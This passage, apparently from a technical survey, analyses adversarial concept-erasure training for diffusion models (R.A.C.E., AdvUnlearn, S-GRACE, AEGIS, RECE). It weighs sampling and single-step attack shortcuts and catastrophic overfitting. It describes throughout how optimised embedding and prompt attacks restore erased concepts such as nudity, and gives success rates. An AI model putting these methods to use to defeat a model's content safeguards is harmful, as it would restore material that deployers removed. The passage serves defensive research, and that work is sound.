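Here z is the noisy latent for the sample (tᵢ, nᵢ). Each sample adds a forward and a backward pass to every gradient step. With one noise draw at each of the 1,000 timesteps, a ten-step attack would need 10,000 pairs of passes to produce a single attack embedding.

### A noisy latent without a picture

An erasure program has no pictures of the concept to add noise to, so it makes the noisy latent with a partial denoising run:

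1. Draw a block of random noise n and a timestep t.
2. Run the scheduler from timestep 1,000 down to t, with the concept's name as the prompt.
3. Stop there and use the half-finished latent as zₜ.

These runs need no backward passes, but preparing the latent can still take longer than a gradient step. With a 50-step scheduler, reaching t = 500 takes 25 steps, and classifier-free guidance doubles the number of U-Net predictions from 25 to 50.

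The noise in the latent zₜ may also differ from n, the starting noise that R.A.C.E. uses as its target. Adding n to an image produces a result whose noise is exactly n. In a partial denoising run, however, the scheduler gradually replaces the starting noise with the model's own predictions, so the noise left in zₜ matches n only if those predictions stayed close to it. AdvUnlearn avoids this mismatch because its target is the original model's prediction for the same latent.

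### One gradient step, one timestep, one noise sample

The word "single" can describe three separate savings:

| What the attack uses only once | Effect | What the attack may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | It changes its perturbation once | The chance to correct its direction |
| Timestep | It sees one stage of generation | Inputs that work at every stage |
| Noise sample | It sees one unfinished picture per timestep | Inputs that work for many pictures |

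R.A.C.E. (Kim et al.) uses one timestep and one noise sample with ten gradient steps, and reuses the resulting latent for the outer update.

Zhang and colleagues write AdvUnlearn's attack loss as an average over timesteps and noise, but their algorithm does not specify how many samples each attack step uses. Going from 1 attack step to 30 added 66 seconds to each AdvUnlearn training iteration, or about 2.3 seconds per step, while the timings in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* imply about 0.18 seconds per step for R.A.C.E. The text encoder is small compared with the U-Net and can't account for most of this gap. AdvUnlearn probably either draws a new timestep and reruns the partial denoising at each step, or averages over several samples.

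Zhang and colleagues run the test attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, for 40 iterations and sample 50 timesteps, so it optimises for many more stages of generation than R.A.C.E.'s inner attack.

### What happens when the sample stays fixed

Suppose the perturbation δ is a single number and there are only two samples, A and B. The attack loss is (δ − 1)² on A and (δ + 0.6)² on B. An attack that uses only A chooses δ = 1, which gives a loss of 0 on A but 2.56 on B, for an average of 1.28. The best choice for both samples is δ = 0.2, with an average loss of 0.64. The single-sample attack therefore finds a worse perturbation, although its loss of 0 on A suggests complete success.

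The average of the lowest losses on each sample can never exceed the lowest average loss, so an inner attack that uses one sample looks, on average, at least as strong as it really is. To monitor the attack, a designer should measure its loss on a separate, fixed set of timesteps and noises.

Using a single sample also has an advantage in R.A.C.E., because its outer update uses the same latent as the attack. Each update therefore defends one stage of generation against a perturbation chosen for that stage. If no allowed perturbation could recover the concept's prediction at any single stage, none could do so on average. Training on single samples thus aims at a stronger defence than necessary, since a real user has to supply one prompt for the whole run. In practice, however, each update removes only one perturbation at one latent, so the model is not guaranteed to learn to resist δ = 0.2.

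### Whether to vary the timestep or the noise

*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* shows that the denoising error for one image and prompt varies widely with the noise draw, but the difference between two prompts' errors on the same draw is much more stable. Its classifier therefore makes better use of a few samples by testing every prompt on the same timesteps and noise. An attack gets the same benefit within a gradient step, because the gradient compares nearby inputs on the same draw. The gradient is therefore probably more reliable than the raw loss values suggest.

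The same study compared ways to choose the timesteps. With a single timestep, accuracy on a dataset of cat and dog breeds was highest near t = 500. With more samples, evenly spaced timesteps worked better than either reusing t = 500 with fresh noise or choosing timesteps clustered around it. The researchers suspect that reusing a few timesteps biases the estimate.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) similarly found, in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, that one noise sample per timestep was enough for a diffusion classifier meant to withstand perturbed images. Using fewer timesteps, however, lowered its accuracy under attack.

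Ten samples should therefore probably be ten different timesteps with one noise draw each. With partial denoising, this takes little compute, because one run from timestep 1,000 to 0 can supply all ten latents. With a 50-step scheduler, the full run takes twice as many steps as the average run to a random timestep. R.A.C.E. could then use a different latent in each of its ten gradient steps without any extra backward passes. None of the papers discussed here reports this experiment.

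The best timesteps may differ between generators. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) found that every timestep gave Stable Diffusion 2.0 nonzero accuracy on images it had generated itself. With the newer Stable Diffusion 3 medium, more than half of the timesteps gave zero accuracy on the same images. The most useful timesteps also changed with the task. A single-timestep attack that works on Stable Diffusion 1.4 might therefore waste much of its training on a newer model.

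### R.A.C.E.'s single-timestep experiment

Kim and colleagues tested whether one timestep is enough for an attack before they built it into training. They took a model from which ESD had erased nudity and used 142 nudity prompts from I2P. For each prompt they chose a timestep t*, with the values of t* spaced 100 apart between 1 and 1,000, and then did the following:

1. The erased model denoised the latent from timestep 1,000 to t*, using the ordinary text embedding c.
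2. PGD searched for a perturbation δ at t* only.
3. The model finished the picture using c + δ as its text embedding.

The attack could bring nudity back using a single timestep, and the attack success rate (ASR) rose with t* above 500. Single-timestep attacks also recovered Van Gogh's style and churches from models that had erased them.

The experiment shows that a perturbation optimised at one stage can also work at later ones, since δ guided all the remaining steps. It is less reliable for showing which timestep is best. With t* = 900, δ guides 90% of the run, including the stage that settles the layout, whereas with t* = 100 the picture is almost finished when δ is first applied. ASR may rise with t* only because δ acts for longer. This would also explain why the attack kept improving above 500, even though the classifier's accuracy peaked there. A fairer comparison would optimise δ at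 each t* and then use it for the whole run from timestep 1,000.

R.A.C.E. samples its training timesteps uniformly from 1 to 1,000, so about half of its inner attacks use timesteps below 500. Kim and colleagues do not compare R.A.C.E. with a model trained only on high timesteps.

### What fewer samples cost

*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (first released in 2025 and revised in 2026) directly measures the drop in attack quality. The experiments started from models from which ESD had partly erased a concept and ran the attack for ten gradient steps, estimating the loss from 100, 10 or 1 samples. CLIP then scored how well images generated from the resulting embeddings matched the concept.

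| Samples | Pairs of U-Net passes per attack | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 26.22 |
| 10 | 100 | 24.97 |
| 1 | 10 | 23.79 |

Each tenfold cut in computation lowered the average score by about 1.2 points, but the effect differed greatly between concepts. Going from 100 samples to 10 lowered the score for nudity from 26.16 to 23.35, and the score for Van Gogh only from 27.27 to 27.24. A painter's style covers the whole picture and probably affects the denoiser's prediction for almost any latent. Nudity depends on what the picture shows, so a few latents that happen to contain no person may give the attack very little information.

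### S-GRACE's method

S-GRACE uses one sample per gradient step and adds information about the concept's meaning to make up for it. A language model first lists 50 keywords related to the concept, or 10 for an artist's style. The attack joins a random selection of these keywords into a starting prompt and then searches for the perturbation that minimises two terms:

```
attack loss(c′) = ‖ n − Φ(zₜ, t, c′) ‖²  +  λ · ‖ T(c′) − T₀(p) ‖²
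```

T is the text encoder under training, T₀ is the original encoder, and p is the concept's own prompt. The second, semantic term is small when T gives c′ nearly the same text embedding that T₀ gives "nudity".

This term depends on neither t nor n, so it has no sampling noise. It is also an effective attack loss against S-GRACE, which leaves the U-Net unchanged, because an input that reached T₀(p) exactly would fully restore the concept. The term would not help a method such as R.A.C.E., which edits the U-Net and leaves the text encoder unchanged. With that method, the concept's own prompt already satisfies T(p) = T₀(p), but the edited U-Net no longer generates the concept from it.

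In the paper's original version, the outer update also compares only text embeddings:

```
outer loss = ‖ T(c′) − T₀(c′) ‖²  −  α · ‖ T(c′) − T₀(p) ‖²  +  β · ‖ T(c̃) − T₀(c̃) ‖²
```

The first term limits how far the attack embedding moves, the second pushes it away from the concept, and the third keeps the embeddings of unrelated keywords c̃ in place. Leaving out the first or third term gave an ASR of 0% for nudity but ruined the model, raising FID to around 90.

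With α below 1, the first two terms have their minimum at

```
T(c′)  =  T₀(c′)  +  α / (1 − α) · [ T₀(c′) − T₀(p) ]
```

For nudity, α is 5/6, so the factor is 5. If one coordinate is 0 for the concept and 0.1 for the attack embedding, training moves that coordinate of the attack embedding toward 0.6. S-GRACE reuses the same 32 embeddings for 200 outer updates, none of which uses the latent on which the attack found its embedding. An embedding that works on only one latent is therefore a bigger problem for S-GRACE than for R.A.C.E., which always trains on the latent it attacked.

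### How strongly to pull toward the concept

The weight λ of the semantic term makes a very large difference. With nudity erased, UnlearnDiffAtk had these success rates:

| Weight λ | ASR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73.94% |
| 0.1 | 12.68% |
| 0.5 | 37.32% |

Without the term, S-GRACE was about as easy to break as plain ESD. Its FID and CLIP score stayed close to the original model's, which suggests that training had little effect on its output for ordinary prompts. The ablation was even clearer for other concepts. With the term removed, the attack recovered Van Gogh's style in 100% of cases and churches in 94%.

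The choice of starting prompt mattered less for most concepts. With a random start instead of the language model's keywords, the ASR for nudity was 14.08%, or two more successful prompts than with the full method. The ASR rose from 4% to 14% for churches, but from 2% to 66% for Van Gogh. A ten-step attack evidently has trouble finding an abstract style from a random start.

The outer loss plausibly explains the rise in ASR at λ = 0.5. The two encoders are identical at the start of training, so a strong semantic term moves T₀(c′) close to T₀(p). This shrinks the difference in square brackets above, so the outer update moves the embedding less. In the extreme case where the attack embedding equals the concept's, leaving the concept's embedding unchanged minimizes the first two terms, and nothing gets erased. This explanation assumes that the revised version kept the original loss.

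The semantic term also narrows the threat model. It steers the attack towards inputs whose text embeddings lie near the concept's name and away from others that can produce the same picture, such as an indirect description of a naked person or an optimised vector unrelated to the word "nudity". P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk add tokens to prompts that already relate to the concept, which may partly explain why S-GRACE does well against them while learned-embedding attacks still often succeed.

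### Why the term helps less with more samples

The researchers also added the semantic term to an attack with 10 samples. They scored the images with CLIP and measured how well the images' distribution matched the target concept's. Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Concept | Attack | CLIP score | Match to the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 10 samples | 27.24 | 0.7236 |
| Van Gogh | 10 samples with semantic term | 27.33 | 0.7043 |
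| Nudity | 10 samples | 23.35 | 0.5969 |
| Nudity | 10 samples with semantic term | 24.00 | 0.5883 |

The term made the images slightly more typical of the concept and slightly less representative of its whole range. For nudity, it recovered less than a quarter of the CLIP score lost by using 10 samples instead of 100.

A simple calculation shows why this should happen. Suppose that the sampled loss leads the attack to the right place on average, with an error of variance σ²/N for N samples. The semantic term instead leads it to a fixed point at distance b from the right place. If the attack gives the semantic term a share w of the influence, its average squared error is

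```
error  =  w² · b²  +  (1 − w)² · σ²/N
best w =  (σ²/N) / ( b² + σ²/N )
```

With σ² = 1 and b² = 0.25, the best share for the semantic term is 80% with one sample, 29% with ten and 4% with a hundred. More samples reduce the random error but leave the semantic term's bias unchanged, so a weight tuned for one sample is too strong for ten. The calculation also implies that the term is unreliable for concepts whose name is far from the right place, even with only one sample.

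The researchers present the semantic term as a heuristic and have no proof that the single-sample attack approaches the result of the full average.

### What the savings buy

The runtime comparison in the revised paper separates the time spent on inner attacks from that spent on outer updates. The last column gives the attack time per embedding. The paper gives no embedding count for STEREO, a two-stage method that learns its attack by textual inversion.

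| Method | Attack embeddings | Attack (minutes) | Erasure (minutes) | Total (minutes) | Seconds per embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | – | – | 40 | 40 | – |
| R.A.C.E. | 1,000 | 30 | 42 | 72 | 1.8 |
| Receler | 500 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 7.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 800 | 950 | 220 | 1,170 | 71 |
| CPE | 608 | 20 | 34 | 54 | 2.0 |
| STEREO | – | 33 | 7 | 40 | – |
| RECE | 3 | – | – | under 1 | – |
| S-GRACE | 32 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.3 |

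Each S-GRACE embedding takes at least as much compute as a R.A.C.E. embedding, but S-GRACE needs about 30 times fewer of them, and its outer updates are few and need no U-Net passes. The attack takes 81% of AdvUnlearn's training time. The embedding counts are not entirely reliable, since the original version of the paper lists 800 for R.A.C.E. and 1,000 for AdvUnlearn, but swapping them would not change these conclusions.

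S-GRACE could use more samples to estimate its loss better and still run much faster than AdvUnlearn. If the attack time grows in proportion to the number of samples, 10 samples per step would raise it from 1.2 minutes to 12, for a total of about 15 minutes. With 100 samples, the total would be about two hours, a tenth of AdvUnlearn's. For R.A.C.E., 100 samples would mean 50 hours of attacks, so using one sample is much easier to justify there.

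Cutting the number of embeddings further does not work. With 16 instead of 32, the ASR for nudity rose from 12.68% to 45.07%.

Newer methods may avoid this computation altogether. *TEA* trains the text encoder in seconds on a small set of prompt pairs, against a discriminator network that replaces the optimised attack prompts.

### When the attack never finds the concept

S-GRACE had its worst results on violence and illegal activity, where UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 37.62% and 73.47% of prompts, respectively. The attack succeeded more often against R.A.C.E., on 68% and 80%.

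To find out why, the researchers generated one image from each of the 32 attack embeddings and compared it with a short description of the concept. They also used the text encoder's output to measure the distance between the centre of the embeddings and the centre of 200 prompts about the concept. The table shows these results with the ASR.

| Concept | CLIP score of the attack's images | Distance from the concept's prompts | ASR |
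|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.66 | 22.80 | 12.68% |
| Picasso | 25.18 | 51.85 | 2% |
| Violence | 22.62 | 24.13 | 37.62% |
| Van Gogh | 21.07 | 69.39 | 0% |
| Illegal activity | 20.83 | 17.80 | 73.47% |
| Church | 20.22 | 48.87 | 4% |

A low average CLIP score can mean that training has already erased the concept or that the attack never found it. For churches and Van Gogh, the first two rounds of training had almost completely erased the concept, so the attack found nothing to recover in later rounds and the average fell. For violence and illegal activity, the embeddings missed the concept in every round, including the first, when the model could still draw it. A designer can tell these cases apart by checking the scores round by round, before running any test attack.

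Closer attack embeddings do not consistently go with lower ASR. Illegal activity had the closest embeddings of all but the highest ASR. For nudity, the distance ranks five defences in exactly the order of their ASR, from S-GRACE at 22.80 to R.A.C.E. at 188.26, and the researchers take this as evidence that closer attack embeddings lead to better erasure. But for violence, R.A.C.E. had the largest distance and a lower ASR than Receler and CPE. The measure also favours S-GRACE, whose attack directly minimises a distance in the same space.

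Comparing centres can be misleading for a broad concept. If half of the prompts about violence describe fist fights and lie at −10, and the other half describe explosions and lie at 10, their centre is 0. An attack embedding at 0 matches that centre exactly, yet it may produce neither kind of picture. The researchers likewise attribute the failure to the breadth of the two concepts.

The concept's name probably makes the problem worse. Kim and colleagues found that "violence" and "illegal act" describe the test images poorly, and S-GRACE's semantic term pulls every embedding toward such a name. More samples would not fix this, because S-GRACE's partial denoising runs presumably also start from the concept's name. Using real images would avoid the problem but require a dataset, which ESD and R.A.C.E. were designed not to need.

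## Replacing the multi-step attack with a single step

A designer can also reduce the compute the inner attack needs by taking fewer gradient steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes only one, along the sign of the gradient. AdvUnlearn has a fast variant that uses FGSM, and AEGIS takes one step per iteration for each vector it learns.

### Deriving the sign step

Write A(δ) for the attack loss at a fixed timestep and noise draw, δ₀ for the starting perturbation, and g for the gradient of A at δ₀. For a small step s, the first-order approximation of the loss is

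```
A(δ₀ + s)  ≈  A(δ₀) + g₁·s₁ + g₂·s₂ + … + g_d·s_d
```

Suppose that no coordinate may move by more than α, so the step stays in an ℓ∞ ball of radius α around the start. Each term contains only one coordinate, so the attacker can minimise the terms separately. The product gᵢ·sᵢ is lowest at sᵢ = −α if gᵢ is positive and at sᵢ = +α if gᵢ is negative. Together these choices give

```
δ = δ₀ − α · sign(g)
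predicted fall in the loss = α · ( |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d| )
```

For example, if g = (0.5, −0.02, 0.1) and α = 0.1, the sign step is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) and the predicted fall is 0.05 + 0.002 + 0.01 = 0.062. A plain gradient step, scaled so that its largest coordinate moves by 0.1, is (−0.1, +0.004, −0.02), with a predicted fall of 0.052. The sign step has the larger predicted fall because it moves every coordinate by the full 0.1, including the second, where the gradient is almost zero.

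### When the approximation is poor

The formula leaves out curvature. Suppose the loss in the example also curves upward equally in all three coordinates, which adds ½·h·sᵢ² for each. With h = 2, the sign step lowers the loss by 0.032, about half the predicted 0.062. With h = 6, the curvature adds 0.09, which is more than the predicted decrease, so the step makes the attack worse, although a step of 0.05 would still have lowered the loss.

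The attack losses of AdvUnlearn and R.A.C.E. are squared distances, so they are curved even where the denoiser's output is linear in its input. Suppose one predicted value rises by 2 for each unit of δ and has to rise by 0.1 to match the concept. The best step is 0.05, while a step of 0.1 overshoots the goal by 0.1 and leaves the loss where it started. The sign of the gradient gives the direction of the best step but not its size, which matters most when the attack is already close to succeeding.

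Sampling noise also does more harm to a sign step than to a plain gradient step. A gradient computed from one timestep and one noise draw may easily have the wrong sign in coordinates where the true gradient is small. A sign step moves those coordinates by the full α, while a plain gradient step barely moves them.

### The two-level view of the single step

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, asked which problem single-step adversarial training of image classifiers actually solves. In their two-level formulation, the inner problem that matches the algorithm is

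```
δ* = the allowed δ that minimises  (δ − δ₀) · sign(g)  +  1/(2α) · ‖ δ − δ₀ ‖²
```

In each coordinate where the gradient is positive, this means minimising s + s²/(2α), which gives s = −α. Where the gradient is negative, it means minimising −s + s²/(2α), which gives s = α. If the result leaves the allowed set, the algorithm projects it back. The sign step is therefore the exact solution of a simplified problem, in which a quadratic penalty replaces the box in the derivation above. The paper stresses that this is not the original min-max problem. The linear term contains only the sign of the gradient, whereas an ordinary first-order approximation would contain the gradient itself.

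In its outer update, AdvUnlearn ignores how the weights affect the defender's loss through the attack's solution. For a sign step from a random start, this effect contributes zero gradient almost everywhere, because a tiny change in the weights rarely flips the sign of any coordinate. But when a sign does flip, that coordinate of the attack jumps by 2α, which the gradient doesn't capture. The paper concludes that strong theoretical guarantees for such an algorithm are unlikely.

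Its alternative, Fast-BAT, takes a step using the gradient itself rather than its sign, and calculates the missing effect. On CIFAR-10 with the larger of two perturbation budgets, Fast-BAT classified 27.69% of images correctly under a 50-step PGD attack, compared with 21.83% for training with a single sign step. Accuracy on unmodified images was 68.16% instead of 44.15%, but each pass through the data took 61 seconds instead of 23. To reduce computation, Fast-BAT sets the second derivative of the attack loss to zero, on the grounds that many classifiers are close to piecewise linear. That approximation would need to be tested again on an image generator, where the squared distance adds curvature.

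The AdvUnlearn paper, which shares three authors with this one, cites it for the claim that a quadratic program can approximate the inner problem and that FGSM solves that program. The cited analysis supports the claim that FGSM solves the program, but it does not show that the approximation is close for a text-to-image model.

### AdvUnlearn with 30 steps and with one

Zhang and colleagues erased nudity with both versions of AdvUnlearn on the text encoder:

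| | 30 attack steps | 1 attack step |
|---|---|---|
| ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk | 21.13% | 28.87% |
| FID | 19.34 | 19.92 |
| Seconds per training iteration | 78.57 | 12.13 |
| Hours for 1,000 iterations | 21.8 | 3.4 |

The attack succeeded on 41 of 142 test prompts with the one-step model and on 30 with the multi-step model. The loss of robustness is moderate, and the change in image quality is small. A designer who has to erase many concepts, or who wants to try several settings before a final run, would probably accept both.

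Cutting the steps thirtyfold made training only 6.5 times faster because each iteration also includes an outer update. If every attack step takes the same time, the two timings imply

```
seconds per iteration  ≈  9.8 + 2.3 · (number of attack steps)
```

The 9.8 seconds are spent on the erasure loss and on five retain prompts, which the program runs through both the edited and the original model. Even if the attack took no time, training would be only about eight times faster than the 30-step version. By the same formula, training would take about 4 hours with two attack steps, 5.9 hours with five and 9.1 hours with ten. Each extra step adds about 38 minutes, so a designer can also choose a number between 1 and 30. The paper's appendix lists a study of the number of attack steps but includes no results from it, so readers can't tell where in that range the robustness levels out.

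Li and colleagues timed both versions on the same model of graphics card and measured 31.23 and 5.43 hours. Their runs were slower, perhaps because they trained the U-Net, but the speedup was similar, at 5.8 times.

### The step or the random start

The two runs differ in the number of samples as well as the number of gradient steps. According to *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, AdvUnlearn draws a new timestep and new noise for each attack step and repeats the partial denoising run each time, which is why its steps are so slow. The 30-step attack therefore uses 30 samples, while the one-step attack uses one timestep and one partially denoised image. Part of the 7.7-point difference in ASR may come from the one-step attack's noisier estimate of the loss.

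The distance that the attack travels probably changed as well. The 30-step attack has a step size of 0.001. Zhang and colleagues state no separate value for the one-step variant, and they do not specify the distribution of the random starting vector. If the step size stayed at 0.001, the single step has a length of 0.001 × √768 ≈ 0.028. What that does depends on the start:

- If the starting vector is about as long as an ordinary token embedding, 0.4, the step changes it by 7% of its length and turns it by at most about 4 degrees.
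- If its 768 numbers come from a standard normal distribution, its length is about 28, and the step changes it by 0.1%.

In both cases the outer update would train against something very close to a random vector placed before the concept's name. In single-step training of image classifiers, the step is larger relative to the random start. Each coordinate of the start is typically drawn between −ε and ε, so its average size is ε/2, while the step is 1.25ε, which is large enough to determine where most coordinates end up.

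AdvUnlearn's fast variant may therefore owe much of its robustness to random prefixes, which could teach the text encoder to suppress "nudity" whatever comes before it. UnlearnDiffAtk places its tokens in that same position. Alternatively, the fast variant may use a larger step. A single step of 0.03 would cover the maximum distance of 30 sign steps of 0.001.

A run with the same random start and retain prompts but no gradient step would distinguish between the two explanations, and would take about 2.7 hours. An ASR near 29% would mean the gradient step adds almost nothing. The paper reports neither this run nor one with a different step size. Anyone who reuses the fast variant should check the step size and starting distribution in the released code before attributing its results to FGSM.

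### Starting from earlier attacks

The starting point clearly matters in image classification. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, compared single-step training with two-step PGD. The single-step models eventually suffered catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness against multi-step attacks, and the two-step model did not. Two-step PGD amounts to one FGSM step from a start that is already adversarial, but the better start costs an extra gradient. Jia and colleagues therefore took the start from perturbations that training had already produced. They tried three versions:

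- **Previous batch:** The start is the perturbation from the last group of training images. It belongs to other images, so it can only help if perturbations transfer between images.
- **Previous epoch:** The start is the perturbation found for the same image during the last pass through the dataset.
- **Momentum:** The start builds on a running average of signed gradients for the same image over all earlier passes.

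The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for the best checkpoint of each run. The third column is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, so higher is better.

| Training attack | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 73.81% | 37.07% | 51 |
| One step, previous batch | 86.51% | 43.30% | 51 |
| One step, previous epoch | 85.97% | 43.39% | 51 |
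| One step, momentum | 86.33% | 43.99% | 51 |
| Multi-step PGD | 82.32% | 48.68% | 265 |

Changing only the start gained 6 to 7 points of robustness without adding time. Jia and colleagues closed the remaining gap to multi-step PGD with a penalty that keeps the model's predictions similar for the starting and updated perturbations. With the momentum start, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 49.00%, slightly above multi-step PGD, in 73 minutes. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) studies the same three kinds of start and likewise notes that they need extra memory but no extra gradients.

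### AEGIS's carried-over step

Li and colleagues cite this line of work for AEGIS. Their preliminary experiments computed the erasure target c′ with ten steps. That was slow, and they found that a single step did not bring c′ close enough to the concept. AEGIS therefore continues from the previous iteration's vectors:

```
c′ and c* ← the concept prompt with a random learned token in front
repeat 1,000 times:
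    c′ ← c′ − 0.001 · sign(gradient of the target's loss)
    c* ← c* − 0.001 · sign(gradient of the attacker's loss)
    update θ, with c′ and c* fixed
```

Carrying the attack over from one iteration to the next suits concept erasure better than image classification. A classifier trains on tens of thousands of images, so each image's stored perturbation is a full pass through the dataset old when it is reused. Storage limits also meant that Jia and colleagues could use only the previous-batch version on ImageNet. AEGIS erases one concept prompt, so its stored attack fits the same prompt, is only one weight update old, and takes up a few hundred numbers. The attack is also applied to new latents as training goes on. After 30 iterations it has taken as many steps as one of AdvUnlearn's full attacks, although the model has changed during those steps.

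Jia and colleagues clip the perturbation to the range from −ε to ε after every step, but AEGIS does not. Without this safeguard, how far a coordinate drifts over 1,000 steps of 0.001 depends on how consistent the sign of its gradient is. If the sign never changes, the coordinate moves by 1.0. If all 768 coordinates moved that far, the token embedding would move a distance of 27.7, about 70 times the length of an ordinary one. If the signs were random from step to step, each coordinate would typically drift by only 0.001 × √1,000 ≈ 0.03, for a total distance of about 0.9.

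The actual drift probably lies between these figures. Some drift may be useful because it lets the attack search a wider region over time. But a very long vector would be a problem because the text encoder normalises its input. A step of length 0.028 hardly changes the direction of a vector of length 27.7, so as the vector grew, the attack would adapt more slowly to changes in the model. Projecting the vector onto a fixed radius would prevent this with almost no extra computation. The published description of c* is also inconsistent. The main text uses the sign of the gradient, but the algorithm listing uses the gradient itself, in which case the limit of 1.0 does not apply.

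The experiments do not isolate the effect of the carried-over step. The appendix varies the rate at which the correction for gradient conflicts grows, but not the number of attack steps, and no run restarts the attack from a random vector in each iteration. Some indirect evidence suggests that the single-step attack is adequate. AEGIS without its new target resembles AdvUnlearn on the U-Net, except that it takes one carried-over step instead of 30 fresh ones and protects other content differently. Its ASR for nudity was 52.11%, compared with 64.79% for AdvUnlearn. The weaker attack may have reduced robustness, but not by enough to cancel the benefit of the other changes.

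In Li and colleagues' timings, 1,000 iterations took 2.01 hours with AEGIS and 1.01 hours with plain ESD. The extra hour covers AEGIS's two attack steps per iteration, one for c′ and one for c*. One-step AdvUnlearn took 5.43 hours, of which its attack accounts for only about 0.9 by the same calculation as before. Most of AEGIS's speed advantage over one-step AdvUnlearn therefore comes from its faster outer update, which needs no retain prompts.

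### Solving the inner problem directly

RECE removes the gradient steps altogether. It edits only the matrices in the cross-attention layers that turn the text embedding into keys and values. Because these matrices are linear, RECE can calculate an attack embedding c′ directly, by asking which input makes the edited matrices W produce what the original matrices W₀ produced for the concept c:

```
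minimise over c′:  sum over matrices of ‖ W·c′ − W₀·c ‖²  +  λ·‖c′‖²
solution:          c′ = ( λI + sum of WᵀW )⁻¹ · ( sum of WᵀW₀ ) · c
```

As a scalar example, suppose that W₀ = 1, editing has reduced W to 0.2, c = 1 and λ = 0.01. Then c′ = 0.2 / 0.05 = 4, which the edited matrix maps to 0.8, most of the original signal. RECE erases c′ with another direct calculation and repeats the process. No step involves a latent, a timestep or backpropagation, so the whole procedure takes less than a minute. However, the solution is exact only for the keys and values, and RECE never checks whether c′ makes the full denoiser draw the concept. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* reports that RECE's ASR for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk was 65.49%. Li and colleagues measured 72.54%, only 7 points below UCE, the method without an attack on which RECE builds. The first paper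 also found that ASR varied widely between concepts, from 10% for the fish "tench" and 12% for garbage trucks to 54% for churches and 64% for Van Gogh's style.

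## Catastrophic and robust overfitting

Adversarial training can fail in two ways that do not show up in the training loss. In catastrophic overfitting, a model trained on single-step attacks suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks while still resisting the single-step attacks. In robust overfitting, robustness on unseen data slowly declines while robustness on the training data keeps improving. Training on multi-step attacks does not prevent this. Nearly all the evidence on both failures comes from image classifiers.

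### The collapse of single-step training

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) coined the term "catastrophic overfitting" in *Fast is better than free*. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to withstand changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, then measured their accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with 10 random starts.

| Start of the training attack | Step size | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD |
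|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Clean image, training stopped early | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Random, training stopped early | 16/255 | 70.93% | 40.38% |
| Seven-step PGD | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

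Training against a single attack step from the clean image gave no protection. Starting the step from a random point restored most of the robustness, and training took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for seven-step PGD, but a step size of 16/255 destroyed the robustness again. Stopping training before the collapse preserved some robustness but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 14 points.

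*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes one case of catastrophic overfitting. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the single-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the single-step attack had been nearly as strong as PGD, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher.

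They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the allowed perturbation. A value of 1 means that the loss is linear there, so a single sign step finds the worst perturbation exactly. At the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The same thing happened in a one-layer network with four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

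### A toy case

Suppose that the harm an attacker can do depends on the distance δ moved in the gradient's direction:

```
harm(δ) = 4 · (δ/ε) · (1 − δ/ε)
```

At the clean input the curve slopes upward, so a single step of size ε moves to δ = ε. The harm there is 4 · 1 · 0 = 0, so the outer update has nothing to correct. The harm peaks at δ = ε/2, where it is 4 · ½ · ½ = 1. An attack with steps of ε/4 would reach a harm of 0.75 after one step and 1 after two.

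To see how training could produce such a curve, write x for δ/ε and let the harm be a·x − b·x². A full step measures the harm only at x = 1, where it is a − b. Training can lower that value by reducing the slope a, which makes the model more robust, or by increasing the curvature b, which may only hide the harm. Suppose training starts from a straight line with a = 1 and b = 0, where the worst harm is 1. It could end with a = b = 4, the curve above, which lowers the measured harm to 0 but leaves the worst harm at 1. With a = b = 8, the measured harm would still be 0, but the worst harm would be 2.

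Collapsed classifiers show this pattern. Wong and colleagues found that PGD perturbations against a collapsed model tend to lie between the clean image and the edge of the allowed range, whereas against a robust model they lie near the edge. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a collapsed model trained at 8/255 and attacked it with single steps of other sizes. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting because the model has fitted to particular step sizes.

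The toy case has only one direction, however, while a real image has a very large number of possible corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained on ten-step PGD perturbations after moving each one to a corner of the allowed range. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD. Training on corners therefore works if the attack finds the right ones, which the single-step attack fails to do after a collapse.

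### Remedies and why they work

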